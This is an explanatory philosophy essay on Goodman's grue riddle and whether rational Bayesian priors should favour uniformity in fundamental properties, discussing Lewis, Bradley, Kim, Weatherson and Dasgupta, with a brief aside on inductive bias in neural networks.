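# Whether rational priors should favour fundamental properties over surface features

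## Two emeralds: why a prior must favour some properties

Inductive reasoning uses observed cases to draw conclusions about unobserved ones. A jeweller who has seen a thousand green emeralds expects the next one to be green too. Such conclusions can always turn out false, because many patterns fit any body of evidence, and patterns that match in every past case can differ in the next. A reasoner can never tell from the evidence alone which pattern will continue, and so has to favour some patterns in advance.

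Philosophers disagree about which patterns a rational reasoner should favour, and about whether the question has a rational answer. One proposal from metaphysics is that a reasoner should expect the world to be uniform in its fundamental properties, the ones on which everything else depends, such as electric charge, rather than in how things look or in whatever properties the reasoner finds convenient. Experimenters can also try to find out which patterns artificial neural networks favour, since these networks must favour some over others to extend patterns beyond their training examples.

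An example with two emeralds illustrates most of the philosophical problem. Each emerald is either green or blue, and someone looks at one and then the other. After seeing that the first is green, how confident should she be that the second is green too?

### Three priors

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident a reasoner is. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. The Bayesian rule for learning is *conditionalisation*: the new probability of a claim is its old probability given the evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, that is

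P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The reasoner gives probability 0 to every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. She has nothing left to decide once the evidence is in, so choosing a prior is the same as choosing how to learn from experience. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, finds "something a bit alien" in the idea that a Bayesian starts out with a settled response to every observation she might ever make.

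The two emeralds allow four colour sequences: green then green, green then blue, blue then green, blue then blue. A reasoner who knows nothing about emeralds might give each a probability of 1/4. This is a *flat prior*, one that gives every possibility in a chosen list the same probability. It makes learning impossible, even though it looks modest. The probability that the first stone is green is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the probability that both are green is 1/4. After a green first stone, the probability of a green second stone is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2, the same as before she looked. With a hundred emeralds and a flat prior over all their colour sequences, a reasoner who has seen ninety-nine green ones still gives the last an even chance of being blue, because she is treating the stones as independent tosses of a fair coin. Neth traces this observation back to George Boole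 in 1854.

The reasoner can also express ignorance by assigning probability 1/3 to each possible number of green stones (two, one or none), instead of treating all sequences as equally likely. Two sequences contain one stone of each colour, so each gets 1/6. The probability that the first stone is green is still 1/2 (1/3 + 1/6), but the probability that both are green rises to 1/3. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gives 2/3, so a green first stone raises the probability of a green second stone from 1/2 to 2/3. With a hundred stones, the probability that the last is green after ninety-nine green ones is 100/101. Thomas Bayes endorsed a prior of this sort in the eighteenth century, and the logician Rudolf Carnap did so in the twentieth.

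That would be enough if colour were the only property to count. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced another. A thing is *grue* if it is green and observed before a set time, or blue and not observed before then. It is *bleen* if it is blue and observed before the set time, or green and not observed before then. Neither definition requires a stone to change colour. Suppose the set time falls between the two observations. The first emerald is then grue if it is green, and the second is grue if it is blue. So green-blue consists of two grue stones, blue-green consists of two bleen stones, and green-green and blue-blue each contain one grue stone and one bleen stone.

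The reasoner can instead count grue stones rather than green ones, and give each of the three possible frequencies a probability of 1/3. Green-blue and blue-green then get 1/3 each, while green-green and blue-blue get 1/6 each. The first stone still has an even chance of being green, so the prior favours neither colour. But if the first stone is green, the probability that the second is green falls from 1/2 to 1/3 (1/6 divided by 1/2).

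| | Flat prior | Equal weight on colour frequencies | Equal weight on grue frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| green, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of a second green stone after a first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A reasoner with the grue prior is doing ordinary induction on an unusual property. After she sees that the first stone is grue, her probability that the second is grue rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same figure the colour counter reached for green. Neither arithmetic nor conditionalisation favours one reasoner over the other.

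### Goodman's riddle

Every emerald observed before the set time and found to be green is also, by definition, grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore equally evidence for "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about the next emerald observed after that time. Goodman called a property *projectible* if its observed instances support the claim that further cases have it. His riddle is why green is projectible and grue is not.

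Goodman pointed out that green can be defined in terms of grue and bleen: a thing is green if it is grue and observed before the set time, or bleen and not so observed. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would find those words simple and would need a date to explain "green". They could therefore make the same objection to green that most people first make to grue, that it is contrived from two colours and a date. Comparing the form of the hypotheses doesn't favour green either, since "all emeralds are grue" is exactly as short as "all emeralds are green", and any measure of simplicity that counts words depends on the language used.

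Neth considers a less familiar reply, based on the order of observations. Someone who samples emeralds at random, and who thinks a stone's colour has nothing to do with when she looks at it, should give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of green stones. Statisticians call such a prior exchangeable. The grue prior is exchangeable for two emeralds but not for three. With two, it even fits the beliefs of a sensible person who is drawing both stones from an urn of two and is 2/3 confident that the urn holds one of each colour. With three, suppose the first stone is grue if green and the later two are grue if blue. Equal weight on grue frequencies then gives 1/4 to green-blue-blue, where all three are grue, and only 1/12 to blue-blue-green, although each sequence contains one green stone.

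This is a better argument than the complaint about contrived definitions, because it appeals to how the sampling works and not to anyone's vocabulary. But it assumes that colour is what stays independent of the time of observation. A grue speaker can demand instead that sequences with the same number of *grue* stones get the same probability. The colour counter then fails, because she gives 1/4 to green-green-green and 1/12 to blue-green-blue, although each has exactly one grue stone. The flat prior passes both tests, but nobody can learn anything with it. Exchangeability also prevents a reasoner from learning patterns that consist of order, because she ignores order. However long she sees the stones alternate between green and blue, the prior with equal weight on colour frequencies still gives a probability of about 1/2 that the next stone is green.

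Goodman based his own solution on the history of language. People have used "green" in a great many predictions, often successfully, and have hardly ever used "grue" in any. He called this record of past use *entrenchment* and held that it is what makes a predicate projectible. The solution fits his general view that rules of inference, including deductive ones, are justified by their agreement with the particular inferences people accept. Many find one consequence hard to accept. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, "grue" would be the entrenched word, and by Goodman's standard they would have been right to expect blue emeralds after the set time. Entrenchment describes how we differ from such people, but it is much less clear whether it shows that they would be making a mistake.

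Appealing to past success instead of usage does not solve the problem, because every correct prediction of a green emerald before the set time was also a correct prediction of a grue one. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, makes the same point about simplicity. Even if simple theories have done well in the past, a reasoner may have a prior on which that record makes some needlessly complicated theory probable, and if priors are unconstrained, she has broken no rule. Saying that past success should count in favour of more of the same already favours some priors over others. Bradley concludes that rational constraints on priors are plausibly the only way to solve the problem of induction, which leaves the question of what those constraints are.

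### Fundamental properties

The metaphysical proposal starts from David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). For Lewis, any class of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the class. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or unrelated. For resemblance to mean anything, some properties must matter more than others, and Lewis singled out an elite minority that he called natural. Sharing natural properties makes things resemble one another, and a thing's causal powers depend on its natural properties.

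Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis called the perfectly natural properties fundamental. Here, a *fundamental property* is a property in the smallest set on which everything else depends. In this sense of "depends", to use Lewis's example, a statue's beauty depends on its shape, size and colour if no two statues could differ in beauty without also differing in one of those. On this view, the fundamental properties of everything in the world determine all the rest.

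Lewis thought it was the job of physicists to list the fundamental properties, and according to Loewer (2019), in *Humean Supervenience*, his examples included mass and charge. According to Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, Lewis would say that being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. This difference is supposed to be objective. On the standard view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, one property would still have been more natural than another if human interests had been entirely different, or if no intelligent life had ever existed. Many philosophers reject this *realism about fundamental properties*, the view that some properties are fundamental regardless of our interests.

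Physicists discover the fundamental properties by experiment, but a prior is what a reasoner has before any experiment, so it is unclear how these properties could constrain priors. Bradley replies that although we need evidence to learn which properties exist in the actual world, a reasoner with a full description of a possible world could tell from the description alone which of its properties are fundamental there. Given a world that runs on Newton's physics and contains mass, momentum and tables, she can work out that mass is fundamental and that momentum and being a table are not, without knowing whether the world is real. She can therefore rank possible worlds by how uniform each is in its own fundamental properties, then use evidence to eliminate worlds. Bradley admits that his approach gives no guidance on comparing worlds whose fundamental properties are entirely different, such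 as a Newtonian world and a quantum one.

Green is a *surface feature*, meaning a property given in appearance or in the raw input, like a colour as seen or the texture of an image. It is not on anyone's list of fundamental properties. Lewis measured how natural such properties are by their definitions in fundamental terms, with shorter and simpler definitions making a property more natural. On that measure, green should be more natural than grue, because grue's definition contains green's and adds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known worry that green and grue may both have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms, which would make them equally natural. Bradley avoids this problem by treating green and blue as fundamental for the sake of the example.

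Lewis relied on the preference for green in his theory of mind. He held that an interpreter who assigns beliefs to a person should presume that the person is disposed to believe things green rather than grue, because those beliefs are the reasonable ones. Bradley points out that Lewis never says why they are reasonable, and calls this a gap at the base of the argument.

### What could earn a hypothesis a high prior

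The word "uniform" has two meanings in this subject. Statisticians often call a flat prior "uniform" because it spreads probability evenly. A *uniform hypothesis* says that all cases share some property, such as "all emeralds are green". A flat prior over colour sequences gives "all green" no more probability than any other sequence. With two stones, it gives a probability of 1/2 to their having the same colour, whereas equal weight on colour frequencies gives 2/3. With a hundred stones, it gives "all green" a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 100, whereas equal weight on frequencies gives 1 in 101. To learn from experience in the ordinary way, a reasoner has to give uniform hypotheses more probability than a flat prior does, and the grue prior shows that she also has to choose the respect in which they are uniform.

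Bradley finds three plausible accounts of why a hypothesis such as "all emeralds are green" might deserve a high prior. On one of them, which he takes from Carnap's late work, high priors go to hypotheses that posit uniformity in *epistemically fundamental concepts*, which are concepts a thinker cannot define in terms of any others. Carnap tied these concepts to the senses, with one family for colours, another for sounds, and so on. Green belongs to such a family but grue does not, so "all emeralds are green" gets a higher prior than "all emeralds are grue", as desired. However, this account makes a rational prior depend on what sense organs the reasoner has.

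The metaphysical account appeals to properties instead of concepts. It privileges hypotheses that posit uniformity in metaphysically fundamental properties, regardless of who is reasoning or what her eyes are like. Bradley defends this account, partly with the example of jade, a stone whose samples look alike but belong to two different minerals. Explanationists privilege hypotheses that would explain the evidence well. Green and grue predict the observed emeralds equally well, so the difference has to come from some other explanatory virtue, usually simplicity. Bradley suspects that simplicity will turn out to be a matter of either concepts or fundamental properties.

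The emerald example doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because each can favour green over grue and was partly designed to do so. We can test the sensory account against the metaphysical one only with cases in which a property is basic to the senses but not to the world, or the reverse.

### Inductive bias, and what experiments can test

The flat prior fails in machine learning too. By the No Free Lunch theorem, which Neth connects to Boole's observation, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under a flat prior. An algorithm that does better than chance on new cases does so because it favours some patterns and those patterns hold in the world. This tendency is usually called *inductive bias*, which covers whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. A network's architecture, the training method and the order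 of the examples can all contribute to it. A network can have an inductive bias without containing anything like a table of probabilities. Researchers attribute an *implicit prior* to a learner when its generalisations look as if it had started from that prior, but how literally to take this description is a separate question.

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell photographs of emeralds from photographs of glass imitations, and the supplier photographed every real emerald on black velvet. The green of the stone is a surface feature. The velvet is also a surface feature, and it is a *convenient feature* too, meaning a property that a learner's build and training make easy to extract and that predicts well on its training data. It will fail as soon as someone photographs glass on velvet. The arrangement of charges and masses inside the stone makes it an emerald, and that arrangement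 is much closer to what Lewis meant by a fundamental property.

No experimenter can test directly whether the network favours fundamental properties, because nobody has a list of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's view implies that we should not hope for one until physicists reach the kind of final theory that many of them seek. But an experimenter can know how a dataset came about, particularly if she made it herself. She might write a program that draws artificial stones from one number for hue and another for lighting, train a network on pictures in which the two always go together, and then test it on pictures in which they vary independently to see which one it was following. Hue and lighting are *generating variables*, quantities in the process that produced the data.

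Generating variables stand in for fundamental properties in such experiments, and they resemble them in that everything in the pictures depends on them. But a programmer chooses these variables. She could have written a program that takes "grue or bleen" and a date as inputs and draws exactly the same pictures, and grue would then have been a generating variable. Such an experiment can show whether a network recovers the quantities behind its data, but it bears on fundamental properties only to the extent that the programmer's quantities resemble the fundamental ones in nature.

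## Jade: two minerals that look alike

A reasoner who follows Carnap and one who follows Bradley will agree about emeralds. They should disagree about a property that is basic to the senses but not to the world, such as being jade, Bradley's example. People once took jade, an ornamental stone, for a single mineral, but some pieces are jadeite and others are nephrite, which look and feel the same but have different molecular structures. A reasoner guided by appearances should generalise freely from one piece of jade to another, while one guided by structure should hesitate to draw conclusions about nephrite from jadeite.

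### Kim and Fodor on jade and pain

The jade example comes from a dispute about the mind. Many philosophers hold that one kind of mental state, such as pain, can take different physical forms, such as a brain state in mammals or an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer. This thesis is usually called multiple realizability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Jerry Fodor used it to argue that psychology cannot be reduced to physics. A reduction would have to match pain with a single physical kind, and the only candidate is a disjunction, such as one state in humans or another in reptiles or a third in Martians. Fodor denied that such a disjunction is a kind that can appear in scientific laws, and concluded that psychology is a science in its own right.

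Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used Fodor's point about disjunctions against him. Suppose we have seen millions of pieces of green jade, and then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. They are all still instances of "jade is green", but Kim thinks we should stop regarding that generalisation as well confirmed, because we have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and no evidence about nephrite. He concludes that being jade is not projectible.

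Every piece of copper that conducts electricity is also a thing that is copper or rubber and conducts electricity. If such instances supported "everything that is copper or rubber conducts electricity", they would also support the claim that rubber conducts, which follows from it. Evidence would then be too easy to get. Some descriptions containing "or" don't cause this problem. We can describe emeralds as stones that are either African or non-African emeralds and still generalise about them, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Kim says that in minerals those ways are structural, because microstructure determines and explains many of a mineral's other properties.

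Kim then argued that pain is like jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If Martians feel pain through a completely different mechanism, the human evidence gives us no reason to expect the same of them, because the regularity depends on how human brains are wired. There could be a science of human pain and another of reptilian pain, but no single science of pain. "There are no scientific theories of jade, and we don't need any," Kim wrote. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, accepts that this conclusion would undermine a widespread assumption in cognitive science, but rejects Kim's argument.

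### What Fodor did not say

Bradley holds that rational priors favour uniformity in fundamental properties, and that nothing deeper explains this principle. He therefore defends it as moral philosophers defend their principles, by looking at cases. For example, someone who holds that pleasure is good has to consider a world that maximises pleasure by containing a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If that world doesn't seem good to her, she has a reason to revise her principle.

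Bradley uses jade as his example. Fodor wanted there to be higher-level laws, but Kim had argued that kinds like jade cannot appear in laws. A follower of Carnap could easily have answered that all jade looks alike and is therefore projectible. Fodor never gives this answer, and Bradley knows of nobody else on Fodor's side who does. Bradley infers that when we think about a concrete case, we are not tempted to project a property just because its instances look the same.

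This is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim reports that Fodor explained kinds as whatever appears in the laws of a science. That view doesn't depend on whether jade looks uniform, so he had little reason to mention it, whatever the truth about priors.

Everyone in the dispute also knew some chemistry. Kim describes the belief that microstructure determines how minerals behave as partly empirical. A Carnapian could start with a prior that favours uniformity in sensory respects, then learn from many tests that a stone's composition predicts its behaviour better than its look does. She could end up as cautious about nephrite as Kim is. Our reluctance to project jade may therefore come from our evidence, whereas Carnap and Bradley disagree about what to expect before we have any evidence.

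Bradley also notes that every piece of jadeite is jade, so "the next stone is jade" is at least as probable as "the next stone is jadeite", whatever the prior. Jadeite is more fundamental than jade but not fundamental itself, and he would rather not rely on degrees of fundamentality. He therefore restates the case abstractly. Suppose a thing of kind F has fundamental property p, and also appears a certain way to observers of a certain type. Bradley holds that this supports "all Fs have p" better than "all Fs appear that way to those observers", and he takes this to follow from the nature of rationality.

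Suppose a physicist detects one particle of a new kind. It has a certain charge, and its track looks green to people. Most of us would sooner bet that the next such particle will have the same charge than that its track will look green. But we already know that how a track looks depends on the detector, the lighting and people's eyes. We would have to set that knowledge aside to learn anything about priors from this bet, and it is hard to tell whether we would then still prefer to bet on the charge.

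The abstract version also needs the assumption that some things with p lack the appearance. If having p guaranteed the appearance, "all Fs have p" would entail "all Fs appear that way". No claim can be more probable than something it entails, so "all Fs appear that way" would be at least as probable, however fundamental p was. Bradley avoids this in the jade case by imagining that jadeite sometimes affects us differently, so that some jadeite is not jade.

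Bradley's version also raises a different question from Kim's. In "jade is green", we generalise about the class of jade, and the worry is whether findings about one part of the class carry over to the other. Bradley keeps the class fixed and asks which of two features its other members will share. Goodman's riddle has this second form, with emeralds as the class and green and grue as the features. Someone could therefore accept everything Kim says about jade and still deny that a rational prior favours fundamental features over sensory ones.

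### New eyes and old priors

Bradley's objection to Carnap does not depend on jade. If you suddenly grew receptors for infrared light, you would gain a family of basic sensory concepts, so on Carnap's account your priors should change. Bradley asks why a change to your eyes should change your priors about what the world is like. You would already have a lifetime of evidence, and it is unclear how you would reassess it, so to avoid that complication he imagines two foetuses with no experiences, who discuss by telepathy what their priors should be. They agree until one gets enhanced eyes, and from then on, if Carnap is right, they should disagree.

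A Carnapian can reply that the constraints on priors depend on each reasoner's senses, so an alien with different senses would have different constraints. Humans mostly share the same senses and so mostly share the same constraints, which would explain why we feel pressure to resolve our disagreements. Bradley grants that this is a virtue of the position and says he has no decisive objection to it, but he finds it implausible that rational priors should depend on accidents of physiology. He adds that a reasoner would have to know which of her concepts are basic before having any experience, and nobody can know that she sees in colour until she opens her eyes.

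### Knowing what is fundamental before any evidence

Bradley's own account seems to need similar knowledge, but only of which properties are fundamental in a fully described world. He thinks the description itself reveals that. He asks us to imagine physics textbooks that describe different possible worlds. A stamp on the back of one, marking its world as the actual one, wouldn't help us decide which properties are fundamental there. Bradley's ranking of worlds is the same whichever world is actual and whoever does the ranking. This reply isn't available for Carnap's constraint, which depends on which senses the foetus herself has.

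If the textbooks called charge "my chemistry teacher's favourite property", nobody could tell from the phrase that it refers to something fundamental. Bradley therefore considers only descriptions that use what the philosopher David Chalmers calls transparent concepts. These concepts, which are supposed to include "electron", give us a direct grasp of what they refer to.

Bradley leaves open how a reasoner would pick out the fundamental properties from such a description. His example of mass and momentum is easy because we can choose mass just by asking which property depends on which. Momentum is mass times velocity, so mass and velocity together determine momentum. But momentum and velocity do not always determine mass, because a body that never moves has zero momentum whatever its mass.

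That test will not always work. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if everything depends on a set of mutually independent properties, many other sets will do equally well. One such set replaces each property with its negation. A more troubling one replaces green with grue. Suppose every stone is green or blue. Once we know which stones were observed before the chosen time, we can work out which are grue from which are green, or the reverse, and neither description contains anything redundant. So if a smallest set on which everything depends included both green and being observed before that time, replacing green with grue would give another such set of the same size.

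Bradley says he wants to commit only to the core idea that the fundamental properties are a minimal basis for everything else. That idea doesn't exclude grue, so he needs something more, perhaps Lewis's claim that sharing fundamental properties makes things resemble one another. Even a reader of the Newtonian textbook who settles on mass must decide which mass properties or relations are fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates, including exact masses such as 3.12 grams and relations such as being 3.12 times as massive as something else.

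### Newtonian and quantum worlds

Bradley's method assesses each world's uniformity by that world's own fundamental properties, so it can't determine whether a Newtonian world or a quantum one deserves the higher prior. A Newtonian world can be highly uniform in mass, and a quantum world can be highly uniform in whatever is fundamental there. Carnap's priors had a similar limit because he assigned them only within a language, which he thought people should choose on practical grounds. Bradley rejects that solution and sets the problem aside. This is a serious gap because physicists often have to choose between theories with different fundamental properties.

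It could also revive Goodman's riddle. Suppose grue were fundamental in some possible worlds. Such a world, if all its emeralds were grue, could be perfectly uniform by its own standard, and Bradley's principle would give no reason to rank it below a world in which all emeralds are green. Lewis's view blocks this, because he held that whether a property is natural does not vary from world to world. Bradley mentions this view in a footnote, but his solution to the riddle seems to depend on it, and not everyone would accept it. Dorr and Hawthorne discuss the opposite position, on which every property could have been fundamental, and find that it raises many awkward questions.

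### Everyday inductions

Real colours are not fundamental properties, and neither is being an emerald. Bradley says his theory assigns priors only to fundamental properties, so it has to explain how ordinary inductions get their support.

Predictions about surface features might inherit their support from priors over fundamental properties. A complete description of a world in fundamental terms settles the colour of every emerald in it, so the probability that the next emerald is green is the total probability of the worlds in which it is green. Suppose a reasoner is 80% confident that the next stone has the same structure as the green one in her hand. Assume that the same structure always gives the same colour, while a different structure gives a 50% chance of green. Her probability that the next stone is green is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If she learns that it has a different structure,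 as when a jeweller moves from jadeite to nephrite, the probability drops to 0.5.

These verdicts about emeralds and jade are sensible, but the numbers were chosen to produce them. Bradley doesn't show that a prior over complete worlds would behave like this, and nobody could do the calculation for worlds as complicated as ours. A world can also have perfectly uniform basic laws and still have very irregular weather.

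The philosopher Brian Hedden objects that raining is not obviously a more natural property than not raining. He asks how naturalness could be relevant when he sees dark clouds and concludes that it will rain soon. Bradley replies that naturalness bears directly only on priors, and that Hedden reaches his conclusion by induction from evidence that includes his memories of dark clouds followed by rain. But clouds and rain are no more fundamental than green is, so this induction also needs inherited support, and Bradley does not explain how it gets that support.

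Inductions across things with different structures are even harder to explain. Someone who finds that nine clocks in a shop show the same time will expect the tenth to show it too, even though some run on springs and others on quartz crystals. Clocks differ in structure at least as much as samples of jade do, yet the expectation is reasonable, because people make clocks to keep time and set them accordingly. Bradley could say that this expectation depends on background knowledge about people and clocks. That is plausible, but it makes the jade case less useful to him, because our caution about jade may depend on background knowledge too.

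### Whether one distinction can fill every role

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson suggests that the properties it is rational to project may not be the metaphysically natural ones. On Weatherson's reading of Lewis, naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to rationality. Lewis's interpreter presumes that people believe emeralds are green rather than grue, and what they mean by "green" depends on what they believe.

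Weatherson therefore separates two notions. Metaphysically natural properties make things resemble one another and are central to laws. Epistemically natural properties are those we may project without first having evidence that they are projectible. Colours seem to be epistemically natural but not especially metaphysically natural. Being an electron is metaphysically natural but not especially epistemically natural. Someone who measures the mass of one electron can infer the mass of another if she knows that being an electron is a natural property, but Weatherson doesn't see how the inference would be rational without that knowledge.

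Another argument comes from Lewis's own theory of belief, on which to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. To believe that all emeralds are green is to ascribe to oneself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, including spoons and stars, so sharing it doesn't make things significantly alike. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. It is much more reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green than that all emeralds are grue, yet neither property is clearly more natural in the metaphysical sense.

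Weatherson thinks we need the epistemic notion, because otherwise our evidence about emeralds would support every prediction about their colour equally. But we don't have to assume that the projectible properties are the same in all worlds, or that we can know them a priori. A property might be projectible because it belongs to a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, or because people in fact project it. The first suggestion fits green and clocks better than Bradley's account, and the second is close to Goodman's view.

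Dorr and Hawthorne are not persuaded by Weatherson's arguments. They think it is too simple to equate the role of naturalness in rational belief with the projectibility of individual properties, and they suspect that the electron example may reflect how we think about electrons more than the property of being an electron. They would rather ask which whole probability functions make reasonable priors. These can't just be the most natural ones, because a function that treats all coin tosses as fair and independent seems quite natural, yet a reasoner with that prior couldn't learn from a run of heads, just as one with a flat prior can't learn from green emeralds.

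They suggest averaging many probability functions and giving more weight to the more natural ones. A reasoner can learn from such a mixture. If she starts by giving equal weight to the hypotheses that a coin is fair and that it always lands heads, then after ten heads in a row she will think the second 1,024 times as probable as the first. But they note that, on this approach, a property's naturalness has no straightforward implications for whether we should project it. Bradley could accept a prior of this kind only if he gave up any simple rule for deriving probabilities from fundamental properties.

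Dorr and Hawthorne also ask whether any single ranking of properties could fill all eleven of the roles they list for Lewis's notion of naturalness. They describe many possible conflicts between these roles without endorsing them. For example, Lewis held that things whose parts match in all their fundamental properties are duplicates. Suppose duplicates can't differ in mass, and a particle can have any positive mass. The obvious way to meet both conditions is to count every exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, as fundamental. But the laws of nature are supposed to be simple when stated in fundamental terms, and a law that had to list each exact mass separately would be endlessly long. Relations, such as one object's mass lying between those of two others, would allow simpler laws, but we would have to give up one of the claims about duplicates. Until someone resolves such conflicts, a reasoner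 who wants to favour uniformity in the fundamental properties may have more than one list of them to choose from.

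## Reasoners who project grue: Dasgupta's challenge

Even if metaphysicians agreed on a single list of fundamental properties, they would still have to explain why a rational reasoner should favour uniformity in those properties. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that they can't, and that people who projected grue would have as much right as we do to call themselves rational.

Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, describes two teams of geologists. One team uses the concepts "green" and "emerald". The other uses "grue", with 2050 as the set time, and "gremerald", which applies to emeralds first observed before 2050 and to sapphires not first observed before then. The first team reports that all emeralds are green, and the second that all gremeralds are grue. Both reports are true if we take sapphires to be blue. Yet something seems wrong with the second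 team, and Dasgupta says the problem is that they are using the wrong concepts.

These geologists differ from the grue reasoner with the two emeralds. She swaps the colours but not the stones, so she expects emeralds found after the set time to be blue, and is presumably wrong. The geologists swap both, and the swaps cancel out. When they infer from a thousand grue gremeralds that the next one, found in 2051, will also be grue, they correctly expect a blue sapphire. But they have to swap other concepts too. Sapphires are harder than emeralds, so a team that kept our concept of hardness would wrongly expect the gremeralds of 2051 to be as soft as the earlier ones.

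*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) describes a stranger community of counter-inductivists, who become more convinced with every black raven they see that the next raven won't be black. Each failed prediction makes them more certain that the next will succeed. By contrast, evidence can eventually correct people who project grue. Suppose one of them starts with equal weight on every possible frequency of grue emeralds and sees 98 green emeralds before the set time. She is then 99% confident that the next emerald, the first after the set time, will be blue. If it is green, her confidence drops a little, and it keeps dropping with each further green emerald. After 98 of them it is down to 50%, and one more makes her expect green. Dasgupta's challenge is to say what was wrong with her before this later evidence came in, apart from her being unlike us.

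### The argument against realism

Dasgupta first set out the challenge in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). The paper is aimed at a good deal of recent metaphysics, including work on grounding and essence, but realism about fundamental properties is the clearest case. As Sider and Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

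1. Realists hold that some properties are fundamental and also that we ought to favour these properties in our theories and inductions.
2. Realists must take this "ought" to be objective, so it can't depend on human interests, culture, biology or history.
3. If we ought to favour some properties, something must explain why.
4. Every explanation that realists offer has a counterpart that favours grue-like properties equally well.
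5. So nothing explains why we ought, objectively, to favour fundamental properties, and realists are not entitled to say that we should.

The first premise includes the realists' claim that it is more rational to project fundamental properties than grue-like ones. Dasgupta aims to show that realists can't account for this claim. They could try to drop it and keep the metaphysics, but they would lose much of their reason for believing in the metaphysics. Lewis argued for a distinction between natural and unnatural properties by pointing to its usefulness in explaining other things, and Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness* lists induction among the notions that Lewis thought we need the distinction to explain. Sider, who identifies himself as a prime target of Dasgupta's argument, agrees that realism needs the claim about value.

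The second premise is meant to exclude Goodman's solution. If we ought to project green only because people have long used the word "green", then fundamental properties don't explain why we ought to project it.

Dasgupta supports his demand for an explanation with a point from Lewis. Lewis criticised philosophers who introduce something unexplained, call it "chance", and then assume that it must guide our expectations as chances do. He said that the name can't give it that role, any more than being called Armstrong can give a man mighty biceps. Dasgupta says the same about naturalness. Andrews quotes him as telling realists not to use the name until they have shown that what they are naming is "something that should guide our theorizing".

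The fourth premise relies on Lewis's own view that every class of things has a corresponding property. If that is right, every class of properties has one too. So besides naturalness, which we can suppose green has and grue lacks, there is a property that grue has and green lacks, which Dasgupta calls *graturalness*. When a realist says that we should use natural properties because they match the world's natural structure, someone else can say that we should use gratural properties because they match its gratural structure. The realist will want to reply that naturalness is itself natural while graturalness is not. Dasgupta rejects this reply because it assumes that naturalness matters, which is what the realist is supposed to explain.

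The same problem arises for priors. A realist might say that naturalness matters because rational priors favour uniformity in natural properties. But we can call a prior *grational* if it favours uniformity in gratural properties instead. Graturalness then matters to being grational exactly as naturalness matters to being rational, which leaves open why anyone should be rational rather than grational. The rules of probability don't settle this, because both kinds of prior obey them. According to Andrews, Dasgupta considers explanations based on laws, causation and induction and finds none adequate. Andrews doesn't contest this part of the argument.

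An appeal to truth can't explain what is wrong with the grue geologists, because their reports are all true. Realists think it is better to use natural concepts even when doing so makes no difference to how much truth we believe. The appeal looks more promising as a defence of a prior, because a prior determines what a reasoner expects, and expectations can be false. The defence would be that people who project green will end up with true beliefs and people who project grue with false ones. But before the set time, nobody can offer this defence without assuming that emeralds found later will be green, and to assume that is to project green. This is the old problem of induction, which would arise even if properties were not abundant.

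### What our interests can explain

Dasgupta's view is close to Goodman's. The abstract of *Realism and the Absence of Value* describes the world as "a structureless mess" onto which we project our categories. According to Andrews, Dasgupta takes the natural properties to be just the ones we prefer. He doesn't recommend switching to grue. As Sider reads him, he agrees that we ought to theorise with the properties that realists call natural, but thinks this "ought" comes only from us.

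The 2025 chapter illustrates the idea with football. Whether a striker is offside depends only on where the players are, not on anyone's tastes or point of view. But in 1866 the rule compared the striker's position with that of the third-last opponent, whereas it now uses the second-last. A referee who applied the old definition today could say something true about where the players were and still be using the wrong concept. The old concept is wrong only because we enjoy the game more under the current rule. Someone who thought the players of 1866 had misunderstood the nature of offside would be making a silly mistake. Realists think "negatively charged" is different, because it marks a division that existed before we did. If Dasgupta is right, "negatively charged" and all our other concepts are like "offside" in this respect.

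The appeal to our interests is more convincing for concepts than for expectations. Our interests can explain why English has a word for green and none for grue, much as they explain the offside rule, which players can change by agreement. But preferring green doesn't affect the colour of the next emerald, so it is hard to see how a preference could make it reasonable to be 99% confident that an unseen emerald is green.

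A follower of Dasgupta could answer that standards for what to expect depend on us, even though the stone's colour doesn't. This position is consistent, but it implies that people with other standards do nothing wrong in expecting blue emeralds until they look. Goodman's theory has the same consequence, and anyone who rejects his theory for that reason will probably reject this answer too.

### Bradley, Strawson and the meaning of "rational"

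Bradley could reject the demand for an explanation. Bradley calls constraints on priors "a primitive posit" and says that they are motivated by the work they do, which in the emerald example is to make learning possible. But the grue prior makes learning possible too, so a reasoner who favours uniformity in grue can posit her own constraint and motivate it in the same way. Bradley also relies on judgements about particular cases, such as jade, but people who project grue would presumably judge those cases differently.

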